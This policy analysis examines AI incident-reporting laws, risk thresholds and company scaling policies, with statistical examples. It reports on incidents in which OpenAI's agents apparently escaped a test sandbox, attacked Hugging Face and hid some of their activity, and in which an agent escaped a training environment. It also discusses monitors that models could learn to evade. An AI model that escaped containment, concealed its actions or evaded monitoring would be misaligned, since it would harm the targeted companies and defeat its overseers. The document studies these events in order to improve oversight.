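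Companies adopted capability thresholds but mostly skipped the risk estimates that were supposed to justify them. Murray and colleagues object that a company that measures only capabilities cannot know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient. Companies have since moved towards assessing risk too, mainly in words. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk estimates as scores, matrices or probability distributions, and allows them to be qualitative.

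Anthropic's August report, for example, calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take this to mean a 5 percent chance of misalignment and a 60 percent chance of preventing the harm, which leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophic harm. Another might take the same words to mean 0.5 percent and 70 percent, which leaves 0.15 percent. Nobody can compare such a statement with a 99.9 percent standard, because these reasonable readings differ by a factor of 13 and neither allows for the chance that a misaligned model never attempts serious harm.

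The evaluation organisation METR reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), working only from Anthropic's internal version. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training, so that conclusion becomes weaker as models improve.

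Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated AI research have saturated, so they no longer distinguish between strong models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but describes it as plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low, but if a developer cannot tell whether its models have crossed it, the capability threshold loses some of its main advantage over a risk threshold.

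### How high a level the data can support

Confidence in a calculation cannot exceed confidence in its assumptions. If there is a 5 percent chance that a gap in monitoring has hidden incidents, a developer whose statistics give 99.9 percent confidence can claim only about 95 percent, however many sessions it adds. Such gaps do occur. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents missed one of the four, and the same blog commentary notes that an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers for chemical and biological risks went unnoticed.

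The levels below are rough judgments on this basis, not published standards.

| Type of harm | Data available | Highest confidence level the data can support |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent behaviours in logged use | Two years of daily counts, with enough cases for staff to check the classifier | 99% for a baseline trigger; higher levels depend on an assumed distribution |
| Rare behaviours in logged use | A few incidents in hundreds of millions of transcripts, often with a shared cause | About 95% for an upper bound, in setups like those already observed |
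| Rare harmful outputs in tests | Elicitation probabilities for about 1,000 queries | About 85% for a forecast within a factor of ten, for up to 100 times as many similar queries |
| Misuse by attackers who adapt | Expert estimates and incomplete records of past attacks | None for a tail quantile |
| Catastrophes never yet seen | Expert forecasts and invented scenarios | None |

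## Incident triggers now in force and how they have performed

California and the European Union require AI developers to report certain incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Each law describes the kind of event that must be reported, usually including the harm it must cause, and sets a deadline for reporting it to the authorities. None states a confidence level or automatically requires the developer to stop anything.

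### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

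1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

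A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

If thieves steal a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft under the first category, even though the thieves can use the weights later. Gomez and colleagues quote a version of this clause that also counts property damage, but the enacted law does not. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it shortens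 the deadline without widening the trigger.

SB 53 could make a company's own pause rule binding, though the law itself does not order a pause. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and comply with a safety framework that covers its response to critical incidents. This gives companies a reason to keep the framework vague. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises that response teams will contain incidents "if necessary", but the section on incidents names no event or probability at which work must stop.

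The July attack on Hugging Face was the law's first prominent test, and it did not have to be reported. A state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). The attack had caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing close to $1 billion in known damage.

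The deception category is harder to rule out. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability, though KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes this kind of evaluation. Mission Local reports that outside investigators found the models had concealed some of their activity. Whether OpenAI had to report this depends on whether the concealment demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the law gives no method for measuring.

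A spokesperson for the emergency office said that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A narrow trigger spares officials many false alarms, but in this incident a developer lost control of models that then attacked other companies, and a law intended to warn of emerging risks should probably have covered that. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down.

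Outsiders cannot yet tell how often SB 53 has worked as intended, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The emergency office is due to give the legislature its first yearly report on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. At the August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

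OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On 18 November the state published recommendations, which are summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The recommendations, which are not yet law, would widen incident reporting, require companies to prepare verified shutdown procedures and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

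*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and argues that California must make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. A trigger that mostly requires death, injury or catastrophe will generate little evidence until the harm is severe.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It is closer to SB 53 than the original was. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the Act adopts SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. The final version also reduces the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

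The deadline is 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Before the final amendment, Berman and Oberfield (2025) wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the 72 hours run from when the company determines that an incident has occurred. On that reading, a company that took three weeks to confirm a suspected incident could report it on day 24 and still be on time.

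The EU AI Act sets a lower bar for harm. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay, and one death is enough to qualify, whatever the model did to cause it. The voluntary Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports, which start when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider has two days to report disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms.

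The breach category could cover an event like the July attack even if nobody was hurt, provided the EU rules applied to the model. Under the Code, providers should report an incident when they think it reasonably likely that their model caused the harm, even without proof. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but an incident report does not automatically lead to this.

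### Thresholds for banks' computer failures

The EU has more detailed triggers for computer failures and cyberattacks at banks and other financial firms. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a firm looks at several measures of an incident's impact. Gomez and colleagues list four of the thresholds:

- more than 10 percent of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
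- effects in at least two EU member states
- a financial impact of more than €100,000

An incident that affects a critical service is generally reportable if it crosses two of DORA's thresholds. The firm must send a first report within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. The breach would fall far short of a catastrophe under SB 53. If the developer had 50 million users, the breach would not reach DORA's threshold for users affected either. But if it lasted two days and affected people in France and Germany, it would cross DORA's thresholds for duration and geographic spread, so a rule modelled on DORA could cover it.

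| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Automatic pause | Level of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from weight theft or loss of control; a catastrophe; or deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None | Confirmed harm or, for deception, a demonstrated increase in catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Broadly similar to SB 53 | 72 hours | None | The company's determination that an incident has occurred |
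| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | One death, or other serious harm; the Code adds serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days | None | Confirmed harm or breach, with a likely link to the model |
| DORA | Usually two impact thresholds | 24 hours | None | Confirmed or estimated impact |

These rules all require more than a suspicion that harm might follow. California's deception category comes closest to an exception, but it requires a demonstrated increase in risk.

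### Fixing the loss instead of the probability

Lawmakers have chosen a loss of $1 billion as a trigger for AI incidents without stating how likely such a loss is, whereas a bank regulator chooses a probability and calculates the loss from it. Converting the $1 billion into a confidence level requires knowing how the damage from AI incidents is distributed.

Suppose we count every incident that causes at least $100,000 of damage. If incidents ten times as costly are ten times as rare, one in 10,000 reaches $1 billion, which puts the legal threshold at the 99.99 percent quantile of damage per incident. If they are only about three times as rare, one in 100 reaches $1 billion, and the same threshold is at the 99 percent quantile. Too few AI incidents have been costly enough to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

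When a trigger leaves out the probability, a court can establish whether more than 50 people were hurt without choosing a statistical model, and developers cannot lower the threshold by changing their assumptions. This is probably the better way to write a law for the rarest harms, where data cannot support any confidence level. But a trigger based on realised harm fires only after the harm has occurred, so it cannot be the rule for when to pause.

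### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested how well escalation criteria detect real incidents. They drew up eight criteria, based on AI laws and on reporting rules in fields such as public health, finance and aviation. An assessor applies them in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Is it on the short list of events that need immediate escalation?
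4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be assessed together?
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, and is the harm severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5)?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems?

Depending on the answers, authorities escalate the incident internationally, issue an alert to share information, or discard the incident. The researchers applied these steps to ten documented incidents and asked what evidence would have been available at each step.

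| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored hacking with an AI coding tool; mass creation of sexualised deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian-funded influence campaign; websites that planted propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot; military AI targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

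The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as the hacking campaign. Two of the five escalations, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, are less well supported. Gomez and colleagues escalated them because their fourth criterion let them add up many small harms, but they report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining those scores, so a stricter assessor could have escalated only three incidents.

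The criteria exclude the school shooting because AI did not cause the attack, although OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged the user's violent conversations. A company's internal trigger should cover such warnings, whether or not its model caused the danger.

### Why existing rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues also examined the EU AI Act and SB 53 and found four patterns that lead to missed incidents. One is requiring confirmed harm even for dangers that require earlier action, such as stolen model weights.

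The rules also assess incidents one at a time. xAI's Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of the deepfake incident. A single image might rate level 2 or 3, but the researchers rate the harm from millions of them as level 4 or 5. SB 53 likewise counts damage from a single incident. If one flaw led to 200 separate incidents that cost $10 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but none would reach the threshold. DORA, by contrast, requires firms to add together incidents with the same root cause.

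Some legal thresholds are also impossible for a developer to test. To detect a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every such obligation, decide what breaches each one and find signs of a breach in its own data. SB 53 sets precise figures, but they leave out moderately severe harm.

Finally, the rules are designed for events with a beginning and an end, but some harms are continuous. For example, roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental health risk each week. A developer would have to report this every week under a threshold copied from DORA (100,000 clients), but never under a rule that recognises only separate events.

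### Monitoring ongoing harm against a tolerance

For these ongoing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring against a tolerance, as financial firms do with fraud. The firms expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a level set in advance. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide at what point disruption to an important service becomes intolerable.

Developers would first have to agree on categories of harm, since OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure overlapping but different things. They would then replace occasional research reports with continuous monitoring. Finally, they would set tolerances, which could cover a sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase over a set period, or a rate that crosses a fixed limit.

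A quantile is a poor guide to the size of these tolerances. If the count varied only by chance around an average of 500,000, its standard deviation would be about 700. A 99.9 percent baseline trigger would then fire at around 502,200 people, an increase of less than half a percent. A change in the number of users or an update to the classifier could easily cause that. The developer would do better to decide how large an increase matters. A 10 percent tolerance, for example, would mean acting when another 50,000 people a week showed these signs.

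The proposal remains untested beyond a small stress test of ten incidents. Even if all ten had been chosen at random and classified correctly, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate was below 26 percent. Gomez and colleagues did not choose them at random, and two of the cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database. They had no independent record of the right answers, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently. The test included no sample of ordinary events, so it cannot show how many false alarms the criteria would cause. The researchers tested their own criteria on the ten incidents, but their criticisms of the EU and Californian laws come mainly from reading the texts.

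The study covers the rules as of April 2026, before the July attack. That attack would have qualified for immediate escalation under the third criterion, which includes loss of the developer's control, but OpenAI first had to recognise what was happening.

### OpenAI's alerts in June and July

On 27 June 2026, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity during a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that responders traced the alert to the company's own AI agents and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Another team had noticed similar behaviour about a month earlier. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July.

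Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, received another internal alert on 19 July, found the link to its agents on 20 July and made it public the next day.

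OpenAI would have met every deadline in the AI laws discussed here, had they applied. It disclosed the attack one day after discovering its own role, well within New York's 72 hours or California's 15 days. But that discovery came 23 days after the June alert, and none of those deadlines covers the time a company takes to understand its own alerts. Shortening a reporting deadline from 15 days to three would not have made the disclosure any earlier.

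After the discovery, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and reviewed each run before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 18 August it announced the 30-minute rule for likely violations of a critical security boundary. It also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity, so if both steps go to plan, the models can keep running for at most about an hour after detection.

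### Who has to prove what

In June, the test continued because staff did not think the alert showed enough danger to stop it. Under the new rule, an activity stops unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI already applied a similar standard to capabilities under its Frontier Governance Framework, treating a threshold as crossed unless it could rule that out.

The new rule also limits staff's discretion over accurate alerts. In June, responders traced the alert to real activity by the agents, and staff then judged that the activity did not justify stopping. Under the new rule, staff would have had to pause if the monitors had classed that activity as a likely violation of a critical boundary, because the alert was not a false positive. Whether staff must pause therefore depends largely on how the automated system ranks alerts, since the rule does not apply to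 those with a lower priority. OpenAI has not published a probability at which a violation counts as likely.

Suppose, as an invented example, that staff receive 100 top-priority alerts a year, of which five are real. Under the old practice, they recognise the danger in time in two of the five cases and never pause needlessly. Under the new rule, they can disprove 80 percent of the 95 false alerts within 30 minutes, and they pause for the other 19 and for all five real alerts. The company stops three more incidents but makes 19 needless pauses, which is worthwhile if the benefit of stopping one incident is greater than the harm of about six needless pauses.

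Better investigation tools would greatly reduce the number of needless pauses. If staff could disprove 95 percent of false alerts in time, about five needless pauses would remain, and the break-even would fall below two needless pauses per additional incident stopped. But the example assumes that staff never clear a real alert by mistake. If pressure to keep working led them to clear two of the five real alerts, the company would stop only one more incident than before, and stopping that incident would have to be worth 19 needless pauses for the rule to break even.

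Monitoring costs money even when no trigger fires. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20 percent, though it varies widely between tasks. If running the monitored models cost $100 million a year, monitoring would add $20 million. That would be worth paying if it lowered the yearly probability of a $1 billion incident by more than two percentage points. OpenAI also acknowledges that its new security requirements have caused great cost and delays to research.

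One case cannot show that the new rule strikes the right balance. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, but it judged this in hindsight. We would need to know how many similar alerts staff had dismissed without harm. If the June alert was one of two, the old practice was reckless, but if it was one of 500, stopping for every alert might have done more harm than good.

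Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded. The August announcement gave no figures for how often the 30-minute rule had been triggered or how many of the resulting pauses were unnecessary.

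## Tightening or loosening AI thresholds as conditions change

AI laws fix their incident triggers in the text, but developers often rewrite their own rules. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions that took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some threshold changes only correct for a change in what the developer can observe, while others permit more harm. Outsiders may be unable to tell which kind they are seeing, because either could raise a trigger from seven incidents a week to ten.

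### What can move a threshold

A developer can adjust its measurement of the risk, the confidence level or the risk tolerance.

| Change in conditions | What it should alter | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| More people use the system | Measurement | The normal count rises, and a baseline trigger rises with it |
| Capabilities grow faster | Measurement, and the confidence level if the potential harm grows | Stricter |
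| Evidence gets worse | Measurement | Stricter, through a wider margin for error |
| Safeguards get stronger | Measurement | Looser, once tests show that they work |
| Rivals take fewer precautions | Risk tolerance, if anything | Looser under some company policies, but critics object |

Faster progress makes old records less useful. If capabilities double every four months and the developer reviews a threshold once a year, by the next review the threshold will rest on data from models one-eighth as capable as the current ones. If the developer reviews it every three months, those models will be about 60 percent as capable. More capable models can also do more damage, and as potential harm grows, the cost rule lowers the confidence level for a baseline trigger and raises it for an upper-bound trigger.

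Changes in monitoring affect the threshold in the same way as changes in use. If monitors that caught 80 percent of incidents now catch 40 percent, the same true rate produces one recorded incident a week instead of two, and the 99 percent trigger should fall from seven to five. A developer that knows its monitors have got worse, but not by how much, needs a margin for error instead of an exact adjustment.

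Stronger safeguards can justify much looser thresholds. If a new safeguard prevented 90 percent of the harm from each incident, the harm from a tripled incident rate in the earlier example would drop from €20 million to €2 million. The developer should then investigate at six incidents instead of four and escalate at eight instead of five, and neither restricting features nor pausing would be worth the cost. But these thresholds are only right if the safeguard still works during the failure that sets off the trigger. A monitor, for example, would not help if the failure were that the model had learned to evade it.

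### When use doubles

When use doubles and the normal count rises from two incidents a week to four, a trigger left at seven gives a false alarm about one week in nine. Raising it to ten, the new 99 percent trigger, reduces false alarms to about one every 2.4 years.

This reset corrects the measurement, but the total harm has still doubled. If the developer tolerates a severe event in 1 in 10,000 sessions, doubling the number of sessions doubles the number of permitted events. To keep the yearly total the same, the developer has to halve the tolerance to 1 in 20,000. Showing that the system meets this limit at 95 percent confidence takes 60,000 clean sessions instead of 30,000, but because use has doubled, they take no longer to collect.

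Resetting the trigger automatically is convenient but risky. Suppose a developer recalculates its 99 percent trigger every quarter from the previous quarter's incident rate. Use stays the same, but the system becomes more dangerous, and the true rate climbs from two incidents a week to four over a year.

| Quarter | True weekly rate | Automatic trigger | Weekly chance that the automatic trigger fires | Weekly chance that a trigger fixed at seven fires |
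|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 7 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 8 | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 8 | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 9 | 2.1% | 11.1% |

The automatic trigger has a 44 percent chance of not firing all year, compared with 6 percent for the fixed one. At the end of the year it moves to ten, and the doubled rate then counts as normal. The UK Health Security Agency's disease alerts probably share this weakness. The agency's model allows for a trend, so it can flag a sudden outbreak but may miss a steady rise.

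The developer can avoid this by updating the number of sessions automatically while holding the normal rate per session fixed until someone approves a change. The trigger then moves from seven to ten when use doubles, but stays at seven when the system gets more dangerous. But if AI agents start to work twice as long in each session, incidents per session may double even though each hour of work is as safe as before. The developer could count incidents per hour instead, but it should not be free to pick whichever unit makes the latest figures look best.

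### Buffers that tighten in a capability surge

Mehta proposes controls that tighten across the industry when capabilities advance quickly and relax when progress slows. These controls, which Mehta calls buffers, are requirements such as isolating a model from networks, restricting its tools, slowing its deployment or paying for independent audits. How much they require of a model depends on three scores for that model.

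One score estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the effective compute used to train the model, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. A model with 10²⁷ operations of effective compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 4 × 10²⁶.

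Another score adds up the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers with better access. Mehta suggests a weight of 1 for testers with full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it queries, so 1,000 hours of query-only testing count as 200 at most. The last score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model with a high potential for damage, little testing or inconsistent behaviour gets larger buffers.

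Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index for deciding when the whole industry needs extra controls. It tracks how fast the total compute-at-risk of the most important developers has been growing. Two faster signals supplement it: whether models have crossed thresholds in tests for dangerous capabilities, and how steeply scores on standard tests of AI agents are rising. The index would guide these controls as the credit-to-GDP gap guides the countercyclical buffer. The authority would have to respond to the index publicly but could choose not to follow it.

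Mehta gives no formula for turning the index into a requirement, so the following one is invented. Suppose the total normally grows by 40 percent a quarter. The extra testing required before deployment is zero days at 50 percent growth and rises in a straight line to 30 days at 100 percent. If growth jumps from 40 to 100 percent and the authority averages the last two quarters, the index is 67 percent and developers must test for about 10 extra days. If growth stays at 100 percent the next quarter, they must test for 30 extra days.

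Averaging keeps one unusual model from moving the requirement too far and makes the index harder to manipulate, but it delays the response. Mehta therefore adds triggers that tighten controls immediately if a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold that the authority declared in advance. Mehta would also set the averaging period at weeks or a few quarters, to match the speed of AI progress.

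The scores can miss an industry-wide surge in autonomy or reach because Mehta scores both relative to the industry leader. If every developer doubled the autonomy of its models, no developer's A would change. The index would reflect growth in computing power but not in what the models can do unsupervised. The standard tests of AI agents might detect some of the growth that the index misses.

The comparison with the countercyclical buffer holds only for building the buffer up. Authorities release the buffer in a crisis, but AI controls should tighten when a developer has a serious incident, which is its nearest equivalent to a crisis. Credit can also shrink after a boom, whereas a pause in AI progress leaves existing capabilities in place. Slower growth gives safeguards time to catch up, but the authority would need to check that they have caught up before relaxing controls.

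Mehta considers gaming the most structurally important way the scheme could fail. Developers could spend testing hours on attacks that others have already tried, or understate a model's reach. A model in a sealed test environment would score zero, although someone could connect it to other systems later. Mehta's remedies include a minimum value for the reach of highly capable models, standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting. Developers would publish their own scores alongside the standard ones so everyone could see the difference.

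Racing is harder to prevent. Developers that expect stricter rules after a milestone may hurry to pass it or conceal how close they are. Mehta hopes averaging and gradual increases will reduce the incentive to race, but they may also create an incentive to deploy early. In the invented example, a developer that deploys at the start of the surge tests for 10 extra days, while one that waits a quarter must test for 30.

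Mehta also makes a political argument for thresholds that move in both directions, which is that rules that visibly relax when progress slows are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only get stricter. This is plausible, but like the rest of the proposal it is untested, and the paper reports no experiments.

### Company rules that depend on rivals

Mehta's index tightens controls when the whole industry speeds up. Some company policies, by contrast, let a developer do less when its rivals do less.

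Until February 2026, Anthropic promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its policy ended that promise and the earlier commitment to pause. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

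| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
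| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here roughly means able to automate AI research. None of the commitments requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, when the danger would be greatest. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

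The commitments also require strong evidence to justify a delay. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors and is 90 percent sure about each one's precautions. If its doubts about them are independent, it is only 66 percent sure about all four, which is hardly strong evidence. Uncertainty about rivals therefore releases the company from a commitment, whereas uncertainty under an upper-bound trigger stops the work.

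In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

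These conditions are stricter than a simple right to match a rival, but the last one sets a minimum that can fall. If OpenAI blocked 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival blocked 50 percent, the last condition would let OpenAI go down to 51 percent. If another developer then released a system that blocked only 20 percent, the minimum would drop to 21 percent. Only the judgment about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI makes that judgment itself.

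A company can also loosen a rule by redefining what it measures. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In July 2026, the company clarified that a model would not cross this threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools doubled the pace while progress from other sources fell by half. Anthropic says the threshold should capture self-reinforcing acceleration, which the company has found difficult to define. That reason is fair, but the clarification makes the threshold harder to cross.

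Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used a sixfold safety buffer. The company removed this figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to show how large the buffer needed to be. The Basel Committee had similar doubts but gave them as a reason for a high confidence level.

### Limits that rise over time

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers adopt common limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that developers must keep building smarter AI, but within such limits. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient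 safeguards before passing each limit.

OpenAI's main reason for sharing the limits is that cautious developers would otherwise fall behind. The company says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training environment.

The suggested yardstick is **perplexity**, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for comparing models this way in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). If a model gives the correct next words in a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 in this example. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions. Pachocki also published OpenAI's record, although it gives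 competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

Four days after Altman and Brockman's post, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Loss describes a model only after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and use tools. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, developers can easily game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

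In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among models with publicly available weights, scores on a broad capability index rose at a fixed perplexity about 52 percent as fast as the overall frontier (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If this held for the leading companies, a strict cap on perplexity would still allow about six months' worth of progress every year. The estimate may be too low because it comes from a period without a cap. Kaplan expects that developers who could no longer improve the first stage of training would put more effort into the rest.

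Some critics object to the limits themselves. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Constantin notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

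Downes's objection goes too far if the safeguards come first. A limit that rises only after a developer proves it can monitor its models is still a limit, just as a bank's lending is still limited if it must raise more capital before lending more. But the proposal varies the threshold without stating a confidence level. Without an agreed standard of proof, a developer that wanted to pass a limit could always decide its safeguards were good enough.

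Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to limit the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents might do once they were more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined legislation that includes a waiting period before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. The period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

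Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that the company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

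Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to estimate what these measures would achieve. The figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days for every new model | About 2 weeks |
| One six-week postponement of training | 2 to 3 days, probably a slight underestimate |

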